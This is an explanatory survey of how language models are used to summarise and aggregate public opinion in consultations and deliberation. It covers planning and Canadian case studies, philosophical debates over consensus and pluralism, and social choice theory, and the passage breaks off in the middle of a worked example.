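# Consensus, pluralism and individual agency when AI aggregates public opinion

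## What it means for software to state a group's opinion

Opinion aggregation means turning the views of many people into something one reader can take in. Elections and polls do it by counting. Governments, researchers and companies have recently begun to do it with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can read thousands of free-text comments and summarize what the group thinks. The result may be a single sentence, a list of statements, or a map of who agrees with whom. Any of these is a statement of collective opinion, and people with power may act on it.

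Town planning in England shows why officials want such a tool. When a council publishes a draft plan, any resident or company may respond in writing, and the council must collate and summarise every submission, as the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) explains. The Royal Borough of Greenwich in London received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and had three months to process them and revise the plan, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by the UK housing ministry, MHCLG. The post is about PlanAI, a language model that Greater Cambridge's planning service built with the University of Liverpool and that Greenwich and four other authorities tried. In an earlier Cambridge trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took officers 18.5 hours. Greater Cambridge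 Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* reports no significant difference in quality. Cambridge's planners still read every submission, but a more senior official may read only one page.

### Five steps from the comments to the page

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. It divides any deliberative system into representation (how views enter), aggregation (how the system combines them) and revision (how the result changes when people change their minds). Collecting the views and reporting the result should be separate steps, because values affect them too.

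The first step is to collect opinions, and the form of the question limits the answers. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes an older experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. Virtually everyone who was given five answers chose one of them, but when people could write their own, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Whoever writes the options therefore partly controls the agenda, and whoever sets the deadline and venue influences who takes part.

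The system must next represent each comment in a form it can compare with others, such as a label, a short summary or a vote. PlanAI assigns parts of each submission to policies in the plan, and Greenwich's planners found some of that tagging inaccurate, particularly where policies overlapped. Better software may not solve this problem. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models matched human labels 93 to 96 per cent of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. When they had to name each comment's main argument themselves, they produced between 137 and 237 themes on average, and all four put a comment under the same theme in only 1.4 per cent of cases. For example, one convenience-store worker wrote that minimum stock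 levels would leave perishable food to spoil. One model classified this as a burden on small stores, another as inventory waste. Both readings are fair, but they would lead an official to different remedies. When the researchers supplied a list of 17 expert categories, full agreement rose to about 30 per cent, but Najera and colleagues think the list suppressed the disagreement rather than resolving it. The study covers one rather technical rule, so the figures may not carry over to a heated local dispute. Someone would still have to decide which differences between people matter, and that is a value choice.

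A rule then has to combine the pieces. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes the instructions its model follows when it writes a "consensus view". The model marks each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, counts each category, and takes whichever holds more than half. If exactly half the opinions agree and fewer than half disagree, the model must choose "disagree". So with ten participants, five in favour, two against and three unclear, it has to write up a consensus against the proposal. There is a respectable reason for such a rule, since a change should perhaps need the support of more than half the group, but it is a choice about how the group makes decisions, and it sits in a prompt where few participants would think to look.

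Other rules use ratings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two that researchers tried in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes group statements. A utilitarian rule picks the statement $s$ with the largest sum $\sum_i u_i(s)$, where $u_i(s)$ is how much person $i$ likes the statement. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the one with the largest minimum $\min_i u_i(s)$, so only the most dissenting person's rating counts. Suppose four people rate one statement 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6 and 6. The utilitarian rule chooses the first statement, by 28 to 24, and the Rawlsian rule chooses the second, by 6 to 1. Both rules assume that one person's 9 means the same as another's. That assumption is doubtful, and relying on it gives people a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

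Reporting a group's views involves choosing how much weight to give them. According to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*, PlanAI writes a short summary of each submission and an executive report that sets out themes, sorts support from objection and maps where the responses came from. MHCLG presents it as a strength that the tool gives an impartial account with no weighting of views, but this is hard to accept as it stands. A report that gives one line to every theme, whether three people raised it or three hundred, treats arguments equally but gives each person in the smaller group more weight. Ordering the themes by volume counts people equally but puts the most common arguments first. Some of the pilot's early reports failed to distinguish how many responses each issue had drawn, and the model needed adjusting.

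Canada's 2025 consultation on AI strategy has a similar gap. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), from the federal industry ministry (ISED), condenses some 64,600 responses from 11,300 participants into themes without counts, though it describes stakeholders as divided between optimism and scepticism. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, from the news site BetaKit, searched the same responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. These figures are rough because a keyword match doesn't show whether the respondent was enthusiastic or doubtful, but a minister who saw only the official themes would not have known the two were that close.

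Finally, tools differ in how much they let participants revise. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a tool, now used in Cambridge, that summarises a comment as the respondent submits it and lets the respondent amend the summary before the council receives it. Habermolt lets users edit anything their agent has written at any time, and it recomputes the winning statement after each edit. There is no final version unless the person who opened the deliberation closes it. This gives participants more freedom but makes the result harder to use for anyone who has to act on it by a deadline.

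### Consensus, pluralism and agency

These choices involve three values. *Consensus* is broad acceptance of the same statement across a group. Members can accept a statement without sharing reasons or first choices. For example, a cyclist may accept a street closure for safety, and a shopkeeper may accept it for trade.

People use "consensus" for at least four standards of how broadly a statement must be accepted. Unanimity requires everyone to accept it, while majority support requires more than half. A third standard requires only that nobody strongly objects, and a fourth requires agreement across groups that usually oppose each other. For example, a town of 100 people might be split over a bypass, with 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and have three statements to consider.

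| Statement | Approve in A (of 60) | Approve in B (of 40) | Total approving | Strong objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Y | 36 | 22 | 58 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 18 | 45 | 0 |

No statement has unanimous support. X has the most support. Y has slightly less but wins a majority in both groups. It would come first under a *bridging* method, which ranks items by approval from groups that usually disagree instead of by total approval. Z is the only one that nobody strongly opposes, but most of the town never approved it. An official could receive any of the three labeled "consensus".

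*Pluralism* means keeping distinct and conflicting views visible and giving them weight in the result. A minority view in an appendix is visible but may carry no weight. Even keeping minority views visible takes effort. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions, and every model was worse at representing opinions that their holders regarded as minority views. The reasons for making that effort concern both information and legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats dissent as informative and warns that premature consensus can silence disagreement. Pluralism does not require endless discussion. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule for groups of AI agents that would also suit people: discussion ends in either a shared position or an explicit account of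 the remaining disagreement.

*Agency* is a person's power to state a view in their own terms (voice), to check and correct how a system represents it (control), to affect the result (influence), and to withdraw (exit). A system can easily grant one of these without the others. A free-text box gives voice, and Cambridge's editable summaries add control. Influence is harder to verify, because a planner can read a comment and file it correctly without changing anything. Cambridge offered a partial exit in its latest local plan consultation by letting respondents opt out of AI summarising while still taking part in the consultation. About 5 per cent opted out, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

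Some writers use "agency" more broadly. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to make it easier to take part without replacing human choice with machine judgment. A council could follow that principle by leaving every decision to humans, yet still give a resident no way to correct a bad summary of her own comment.

Consensus and pluralism also conflicted in the Canadian consultation. Besides the public survey, the government asked a task force of 28 experts for advice and analysed their 32 reports with the same AI-assisted method. Nearly all the experts agreed that people will not adopt AI without trusting it, but they split on regulation. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and handicap domestic firms. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*,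 found that the official summary presented trust as a settled objective and left out most of the dispute. Geist also relied on AI summaries, so he was comparing one machine reading with another, but the expert reports are public and anyone can check them. The experts did agree on trust, but in terms loose enough for both sides of the regulation dispute to accept.

In New York, giving respondents a voice, which is part of agency, also helped to find widely popular ideas that officials had not thought of or would have worded more vaguely. In October 2010 the Mayor's Office opened a *wiki survey*, a survey that its own respondents help to write. It asked which of two ideas would do more for "a greener, greater New York City", showed a new pair after each answer, and let anyone add an idea for later respondents to vote on. The office started with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people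 gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 ideas, of which the office accepted 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The top one called for a ban on fracking in the city's watershed; staff told Salganik and Levy that they would have written "protect the watershed". Respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so the best scored very high. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, so the results show only what was popular among people who came to the site.

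### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that mass participation, political equality and deliberation conflict, so familiar institutions secure only two of the three. A national vote gives everyone an equal say but little reason to study the question. An online forum lets anyone argue at length, but people with time and organisation behind them dominate. A deliberative poll brings together a random sample of people with balanced briefing papers and competing experts, which secures equality and deliberation but excludes almost everyone else. Deliberation can change opinions substantially. In one such poll in Japan, support for privatising pensions fell from 69 per cent before the discussions to 29 per cent after them. Fishkin does not consider the conflict between the three goals unavoidable. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday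 on which the whole country would deliberate in small groups.

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask whether AI mediators could ease the trilemma, since software can read far more opinions than a human facilitator. Even complete success would leave the tension between consensus, pluralism and agency in place, because Fishkin's three goals concern who takes part and under what conditions, while these values concern what the group produces and how much control each person keeps over it. Somebody would still have to write the group's statement after Fishkin's holiday. Twelve neighbours who all attend, speak equally and think hard meet all three of his goals, but they must still choose between one joint statement and a record of their split, and decide whether a member may correct the minutes.

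### From counting votes to reading text

Opinion polls reach many people, but they ask a few fixed questions whose wording can sway the answers. Wiki surveys still count answers, but they follow three principles: accept as much or as little as each person wants to give, let respondents add their own options, and use earlier answers to choose what to ask next. Salganik and Levy's website All Our Ideas had hosted about 6,000 of these surveys by 2015. Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's short statements, added a map of the groups voters fall into. Language models then made it practical to collect opinions in ordinary prose and report the results in prose.

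Wiki surveys already involved some guessing. Nobody sees every pair of ideas, so Salganik and Levy estimate a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each idea, where the entry $\theta_{j,i}$ is how much respondent $j$ values idea $i$. Where a person has answered little, the statistical model leans on what other people said. The score of an idea is then its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent:

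$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{100}{J(K-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k \neq i} \Phi(\hat\theta_{j,i} - \hat\theta_{j,k})$$

Here $J$ is the number of respondents, $K$ the number of ideas, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in value into a probability. A score of 50 means an idea is as likely to lose as to win. Well before language models arrived, then, software was estimating people's views on things they had never seen.

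With a language model, people aren't limited to a fixed list of options. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, point out that people generate and refine alternatives as they deliberate, so a method has to search for proposals and gather preferences at the same time. A language model can draft a compromise that no participant wrote, and can estimate from someone's paragraph how that person would rank it. It can also take account of people's reasons, which a tally of votes discards. But nobody can check the result with a recount. Two clerks who add up the same ballots under the same rule get the same total, whereas the four models in the food-benefits study produced different themes from the same comments. Flanigan and Volić call it a mistake to collect free text, ask a model for a summary and treat the result as democratic judgment. They would use the model to translate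 what people express into mathematical objects that an explicit rule can combine and the public can inspect.

Different kinds of evidence can each partly answer whether such designs can serve consensus, pluralism and agency together. Philosophical argument helps in judging which value should give way, but gives little indication of how often one must. Proofs establish what a rule can guarantee, under assumptions about preferences that real people may not meet. Researchers can isolate a method's effect by running rival methods on the same recorded opinions, but no participants are there to object to the output. Experiments with participants show whether people accept a statement or change their minds, usually with little at stake. Deployed platforms and case reports from consultations involve real deadlines and officials with their own interests, but rarely allow a comparison with what would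 have happened otherwise. A prototype proves that a design can be built and gives early evidence of how people use it. Surveys record what people want AI to do in collective decisions, which may differ from what they will tolerate after a decision goes against them.

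## Philosophical arguments over whether deliberation should aim at agreement

A designer who builds software to find the statement most people accept takes a side in an old dispute in political philosophy. Deliberative democrats hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens, not just from a count of votes, but they have never settled whether that reasoning should end in agreement. A town council choosing a tool needs to know what each objection to agreement applies to. If an objection applies to all aggregation, the council shouldn't use software to summarize what residents think. If it applies only to single statements, the council can use software that produces several statements or a map of opinions. If it applies only to undisclosed objectives, the council can meet it by publishing the rule the software follows.

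### What Habermas and Rawls ask people to agree on

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas calls a norm valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. He means agreement they could reach in a discussion that excludes nobody, where all can speak and question on equal terms and only the better argument changes minds. Real meetings fall short of this, so neither agreement nor disagreement in one proves whether a norm is valid.

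In the theory, people who argue presuppose that agreement is possible. They have to be open to it, but they needn't expect it. A resident who gives her neighbour reasons why a bypass is unjust treats them as reasons that should count for him too. If she thought no reason could ever move him, she would be bargaining with him or pressuring him.

Habermas also separates consensus from compromise. A consensus in his sense rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, while the parties to a compromise can each have their own reasons. He accepts compromise where interests conflict, provided the bargaining is fair. By this standard, the cyclist and the shopkeeper who accept a street closure for different reasons have compromised. If an AI mediator records only whether people endorse its statement, even unanimous endorsement doesn't show that they reached a consensus in this sense. Habermas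 treats a majority vote as an interim result that the minority accepts while keeping the right to reopen the argument.

The American philosopher John Rawls argues in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason carefully will still arrive at incompatible religious and moral views, and that a state could make them share one only by force. He therefore seeks agreement only on the basic principles of justice behind a constitution. A Catholic and an atheist may both endorse religious liberty, each for reasons drawn from their own view. Rawls calls this an *overlapping consensus* and distinguishes it from a truce, which either side would break once it was strong enough to win.

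Under Rawls's idea of *public reason*, citizens debating constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept. An appeal to one group's scripture isn't enough. Citizens can meet this duty and still disagree, and then they vote. Rawls makes agreement on a framework a condition of legitimate and stable government, but not the goal of every discussion, and most disputes over a bypass would fall outside his theory.

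So neither philosopher gives a council a reason to push a town towards one statement about its bypass. But a council can use their arguments to judge how it treats the people it overrules, by asking whether it could defend the decision to them with reasons they have some cause to accept.

### Objections to consensus as an aim

Nicholas Rescher wrote *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus* (1993) partly as an answer to Habermas. He argues that people have different experiences, and so different evidence, which can make it rational for them to draw different conclusions. A group can therefore reason well without agreeing. It can also act without agreeing, as long as people who think a decision wrong are willing to live with it, which Rescher calls *acquiescence*. For example, a councillor who loses a vote on a bypass can accept the result without changing her mind.

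People also acquiesce for bad reasons. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer also lives with the decision. To distinguish his case from the councillor's, Rescher needs a standard of fair terms. A follower of Habermas or Rawls will insist that the tenant be able to accept that standard, which brings agreement back at the level of procedure. Rescher could answer that people merely put up with constitutions too. This is probably true of many countries, but he would still have to explain in some other way why the tenant was wronged. His argument is compatible with every kind of aggregation. It mainly changes the question that survey respondents should be asked, from "do you agree?" to "could you live with this?"

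The political theorist Chantal Mouffe regards conflict and power as permanent parts of politics. She argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that every settlement leaves somebody out, and that calling it a rational consensus makes those people look unreasonable. If they find no legitimate outlet for their opposition, they may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Mouffe wants institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over what liberty and equality mean but accept each other's right to do so. This view is known as *agonism*.

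Mouffe concedes that the adversaries in her theory already agree on a good deal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, follows the theorist Patchen Markell in treating her view and Habermas's as complementary, because Habermas also wants every result to stay open to challenge. Agonism gives little help to anyone with a deadline, though. Greenwich's planners had to revise their plan on schedule whether or not residents had finished arguing. Mouffe can accept that a council has to decide, but she objects to presenting the decision as what all reasonable people think. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to a single statement with no record of who rejected it.

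Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders object to how people have to talk to reach agreement. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), Young argues that norms of calm, general and orderly argument favour people with the education and confidence to speak that way, and that appeals to the common good can press less privileged people to set their grievances aside. She wants deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. Sanders's *Against Deliberation* (1997) draws on studies of American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and were more often chosen as foreman. She proposes testimony, in which people describe their situation in their own words without having to look for common ground.

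One reply is that listeners who discount a speaker's arguments may also discount her testimony, so the remedy is better listening and fairer turn-taking. Young continued to defend deliberation in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), with a wider idea of what counts as a contribution. Software removes part of the problem, since nobody can interrupt a written comment or hear its author's accent, but the model that reads the comment may be biased. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a system which predicts people's preferences may do worse for those who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest an AI coach to help such people express themselves, but warn that coaching risks manipulation. A coach that turned a tenant's angry story into a measured proposal would also impose the norm that Young criticised. Her argument applies to maps and lists of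 statements as much as to a single statement, because the damage happens before anyone combines the views. It supports keeping the original words available rather than abandoning aggregation.

### Agreement on what the disagreement is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, take a middle position. They accept that people will differ in their values, beliefs and preferences, and look for *meta-consensus*, a higher-level agreement about those differences. Normative meta-consensus means people recognise the competing values as legitimate. Epistemic meta-consensus means they find the competing factual beliefs credible. Preference meta-consensus means they agree on which options are acceptable and what is at stake in choosing between them.

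Suppose some people in the bypass town want quiet streets and others want to protect farmland. They have normative meta-consensus if each side grants that the other is defending something worthwhile. They have epistemic meta-consensus if both accept that the traffic forecasts are uncertain enough for a sensible person to doubt them. They have preference meta-consensus if they agree that the options are two possible routes or no road, and that the choice depends on how much farmland to give up for a given reduction in traffic. Nobody has to change their first choice to reach any of these agreements. A shared understanding of the options also makes majority votes less likely to cycle, with each option losing to another.

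A later article, *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007), adds a second outcome that good deliberation should produce, *inter-subjective rationality*. The more two participants share values and beliefs, the more similarly they should tend to rank the options. Researchers can check this by comparing every pair of participants before and after a discussion. The measure depends little on whether people end up agreeing. An evenly split group can do well on it, and a group whose members all chose the same option for unrelated reasons would do badly.

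The weak point of meta-consensus is deciding what counts as legitimate. If the council's list left out "no road", almost everyone might accept the list except the people who wanted that option, and Mouffe's complaint would then apply to the meta-consensus itself. Dryzek and Niemeyer anticipate this, and ask for close attention to what a meta-consensus contains and how people came to it.

Tessler and colleagues use "meta-consensus" differently, to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair, which is closer to Rescher's acquiescence. A group could accept a result as fair while still thinking its opponents' values illegitimate, so evidence that people accept an AI mediator's statement wouldn't show meta-consensus in the original sense. Tessler and colleagues come closer to that sense when they suggest that a mediator could report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on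 another. A vote or negotiation could then start from the point they disagree on.

### Who chose agreement as the goal?

The Habermas Machine has drawn most of the philosophical criticism of AI mediators. Participants write their opinions privately, one language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule picks a winning statement from the predicted rankings, the participants criticise that statement, and the system revises it. Its designers named the system after Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

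Palomo Hernández calls this a misreading and cites a 2022 article in which Habermas describes consensus as unattainable. The designers' sentence roughly summarizes what Habermas thinks would happen in ideal conditions, but it is a mistake to treat it as support for seeking agreement in a short online exercise, where conditions are far from ideal and participants never reply to one another.

Palomo Hernández also lists choices that the designers made before anyone took part. The designers judged the process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability. A language model wrote the discussion questions from a list of examples, and the designers removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", and he points out that "further" may suggest taxes have already risen a lot. Participants had to write an opinion,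 rank some statements, write a critique and rank again.

His complaint about the questions applies more to the experiments than to the tool, as he admits, since a group could bring its own questions. He also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, but its predecessor was the one that used the utilitarian rule. His objection that participants don't exchange arguments is stronger. It applies to any method that replaces discussion, including an opinion poll, though not to one that reports on a discussion people have already had.

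His main objection is that the design requires agreement, so a discussion that ends in honest disagreement counts as a failure. He could have added that a voting rule forced to pick one of several drafts will pick one even if everybody dislikes them all. Unless a draft describes the split, the system cannot report that the group has no common ground. This objection applies to systems that output a single statement, and a designer can largely meet it by adding a "none of these" option or by always including drafts that describe the dispute.

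Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and how it affects people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads him as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, which people lose when they can't contest how a system represents them. For example, a person in an argument accepts or rejects someone else's reasons, but a mediator that searches through drafts for the wording she is most likely to accept may find wording that pleases her without giving her a better reason.

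Zaghouani proposes a remedy that makes the goal explicit. The system would choose the statement $s$ that maximises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{Endorse}(s) + \beta \cdot \text{Cov}(s) + \gamma \cdot \text{Div}(s) - \delta \cdot \text{Era}(s)$$

The terms stand for predicted endorsement, coverage of the main groups of opinion, representation of minority groups, and the erasure of important criticisms. If $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are zero, only endorsement matters. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on limits for the weights beforehand, and every statement would have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. This would deal with hidden objectives and help keep disagreement visible. It wouldn't fully answer Volpe's objection, because the system would still search for wording that scores well, and predicted approval would still be part of the score. His objection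 applies to systems that write text to win approval, not to tools that count votes on statements people wrote themselves.

The writer HennyGe Wichers makes the same complaint to a wider audience in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine Noema. She argues that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so settled whether democracy aims at consensus "before anyone logged on". She takes from Isaiah Berlin the idea that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently, so politics can only manage the conflict. On this view, democracy's merit is that losers keep their standing and can try again.

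This is largely right as a criticism of the measurement. A trial that counts narrower divisions as a success can't show whether a group had good reason to stay divided, though the designers also checked how much weight minority opinions received, so convergence wasn't their only measure. Wichers goes further and calls the problem categorical, because every AI system must optimise something and thereby favours some values. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a majority vote, which fixes what counts as winning before anyone votes, and to a map of opinion, which requires someone to decide which differences to draw. Yet Wichers approves of AI that maps lines of conflict without choosing a side, so in practice her argument is against systems that end in one endorsed statement.

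She argues more persuasively that publishing a system's code doesn't give the people subject to its values a way to challenge them. Citizens can campaign to change an electoral law, but residents who dislike a mediator's objective usually have nowhere to complain, even if they can read the objective online. Disclosure alone is therefore not enough, and a council would also have to give residents some say over the objective.

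Wichers contrasts the Habermas Machine with a chatbot that the Japanese party Team Mirai used before a lower house election. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions, which helped the party notice a minority of voters who doubted the consumption tax cuts that other parties were promising. The party chose to represent them and won 11 seats, though nobody can tell how many of those were due to the chatbot. The example shows that software can gather opinions and leave the political choice to people whom voters can remove. But the contrast with the Habermas Machine is weaker than Wichers suggests, because Tessler and colleagues also describe the machine's statements as non-binding proposals for people to approve or reject.

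Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that treating democracy's troubles as problems for technology to fix takes the politics out of them and bypasses the groups that connect citizens to the state. They think democracy needs mass politics and collective actors, which would include parties, unions and movements, so a better objective or a more open one would not satisfy them. Their objection applies to every method that gathers opinions one person at a time. It also applies to citizens' assemblies that use no software, so it is only partly about AI. It gives less reason to oppose a tool like Team Mirai's, which served a party.

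### Which democratic tasks to give a language model

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) judge four uses of language models against six values that make democracy worth having, regardless of what the models' designers intended. Democratic procedures affirm citizens' equality, authorise and check those who hold power, and let people exercise civic virtue by taking part. These procedures also reconcile competing interests, change people's preferences through contact with others, and draw on collective intelligence.

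| Use | Possible benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising submissions | Officials can take in far more public comment | Models may miss rare but important points, and nobody can hold a model to account |
| Aggregating opinions into new statements | May reveal a compromise | People on the losing side can't inspect how the model reached the result |
| Representing individual voters | Wider participation for little effort | Citizens don't take part themselves or change their minds by meeting opponents |
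| Facilitating discussion | Mostly harmless | Reluctance to take part is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators |

Lazar and Manuali reject the use of language models to settle conflicts between interests. They argue that a procedure for that purpose should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that a majority vote with protection for basic rights qualifies. Someone who loses a vote can see how she lost, which gives her a reason to accept the result. She has no such reason if she loses because of how a model interpreted a pile of comments, and she can't rule out bias or tampering. They also doubt that politics lacks proposals. A new statement may win approval because it is vague, or because people in a low-stakes experiment are unusually willing to compromise.

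Like Flanigan and Volić's warning about AI summaries, this argument is an objection to leaving the decisive step to a language model, even one whose objective is public, and not to aggregation as such. The objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Anyone could recompute its simulated election from the rankings, but a model predicts those rankings. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. If everyone did so, the election would rest on people's own rankings, though a model would still have written the candidate statements.

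Lazar and Manuali see more promise in the *informal public sphere*, where people look for information, argue and form opinions without making official decisions. There, models could translate, explain policy or help people find views outside their usual reading. They acknowledge that the boundary between this sphere and the formal one isn't sharp. A planning consultation is a borderline case, because the comments aren't votes but officials must take account of them. Lazar and Manuali would allow AI summaries in such cases if the summaries met a higher standard than people apply to human clerks, partly because one model's bias can affect many consultations at once.

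Enríquez and colleagues accept much of this but still argue for large-scale AI-supported deliberation. They too would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. Their main argument is that in-person deliberation leaves most people out, a concern also found in Fishkin's trilemma. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, whereas software can, at little extra cost per participant, group comments, moderate discussion and prompt people to reflect. In-person meetings may well build more trust, as Lazar and Manuali suspect, but only among the people who attend.

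Enríquez and colleagues value deliberation mainly for the way it transforms disagreement. They think it makes people better informed, more tolerant of opposing views and more willing to accept outcomes they didn't want. In an experiment by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to explain their own position and added no information. Extreme positions became less common, apparently because people got better at seeing other perspectives. Enríquez and colleagues warn that a system that produced consensus without this kind of human work would lose the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. They acknowledge that their evidence shows only that individual components can work in well-designed settings, not that whole systems do so reliably.

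To keep AI from replacing deliberation, they distinguish software that discovers consensus among statements people wrote from software that generates a consensus statement. This distinction would answer much of Volpe's worry, but it is hard to maintain. Their example of discovery is a 2023 project by Andrew Konya and colleagues, which ranked participants' responses to find ones that people from different groups supported. According to Lazar and Manuali, a language model then summarised those responses and used them to write new policy proposals, so the project did both. Experts and participants refined the proposals, and the public could vote on each one. That vote is probably a better safeguard than a ban on generated text, because it lets people reject a sentence that none of them wrote.

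## What social choice theory proves about choosing one statement for a group

If residents approve several drafts of a group statement, they still need a rule for choosing one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Its theorems don't depend on where the options come from, so they apply to drafts from a language model as much as to candidates in an election.

Suppose a council asks 100 residents to rate five statements about a shopping street. Ratings run from 0 to 5, and the council counts 3 or more as approval.

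| Statement | 52 pedestrians | 29 traders | 19 disabled residents | Residents approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: "close it to cars" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| b: "keep it open" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| c: "guarantee disabled access" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| d: "make it safe and pleasant" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| e: "close it at weekends, with disabled access" | 4 | 2 | 4 | 71 |

Everyone approves of d, so it has the highest total approval. It also wins if the council compares the statements by their approval in the group that likes each one least, because every other statement has a group where nobody approves of it. But d leaves out cars, which are what the residents disagree about. Under majority voting, a beats each rival head-to-head because the 52 pedestrians prefer it to everything else, although the traders rated it 0 and the disabled residents 1. Neither approach picks e, which settles the question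 of cars and is supported by 71 residents.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that head-to-head votes may not produce a winner. Suppose there is one resident from each group and the only statements are a, b and c. The trader ranks them b, c, a, and the disabled resident ranks them c, a, b. The pedestrian in the table would rank them a, c, b, but suppose she ranks them a, b, c because she fears that guaranteed access will bring more parking bays. Now two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever statement the council publishes, a majority prefers one specific alternative. Adding e breaks this cycle because e beats all the others, but there may not be such a compromise.

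In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond head-to-head voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns everybody's rankings into one group ranking:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
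- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees (weak Pareto).
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Many familiar rules break the last condition. A Borda count, for example, gives each statement 4 points for every first place, 3 for every second and so on down to 0. On the street, e wins with 271 points, d gets 229 and a gets 227. If the traders came to dislike c more than a and swapped their bottom two, a would gain 29 points and overtake d, even though nobody had changed how they rank a against d.

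Arrow's theorem matters less when people's preferences have some structure. Without c, the other four statements line up from most to least restrictive of cars: a, e, d, b. Each resident has a favourite point on that line and likes statements less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. On the street the median resident is a pedestrian, so a still wins. Statement c doesn't fit on the line because it concerns access as well as traffic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that deliberation moves people's preferences towards such a structure even when it doesn't bring agreement.

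Cycles and similar paradoxes may also be rare. Flanigan and Volić describe a database of about 3,000 ranked elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, chose the same winner as head-to-head methods more than 99 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence about AI mediators than about elections, because the voters were choosing between named politicians, whereas a language model can produce hundreds of drafts that differ by a phrase.

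### Why a report of majority views can contradict itself

Most consultation reports list the majority view on each point rather than ranking statements, and this causes a separate problem. Suppose the residents agree that the council should close the street only if it is dangerous and traffic has another way round.

| | Is the street dangerous? | Is there another way round? | Should the council close it? |
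|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | yes | yes | yes |
| Trader | yes | no | no |
| Disabled resident | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

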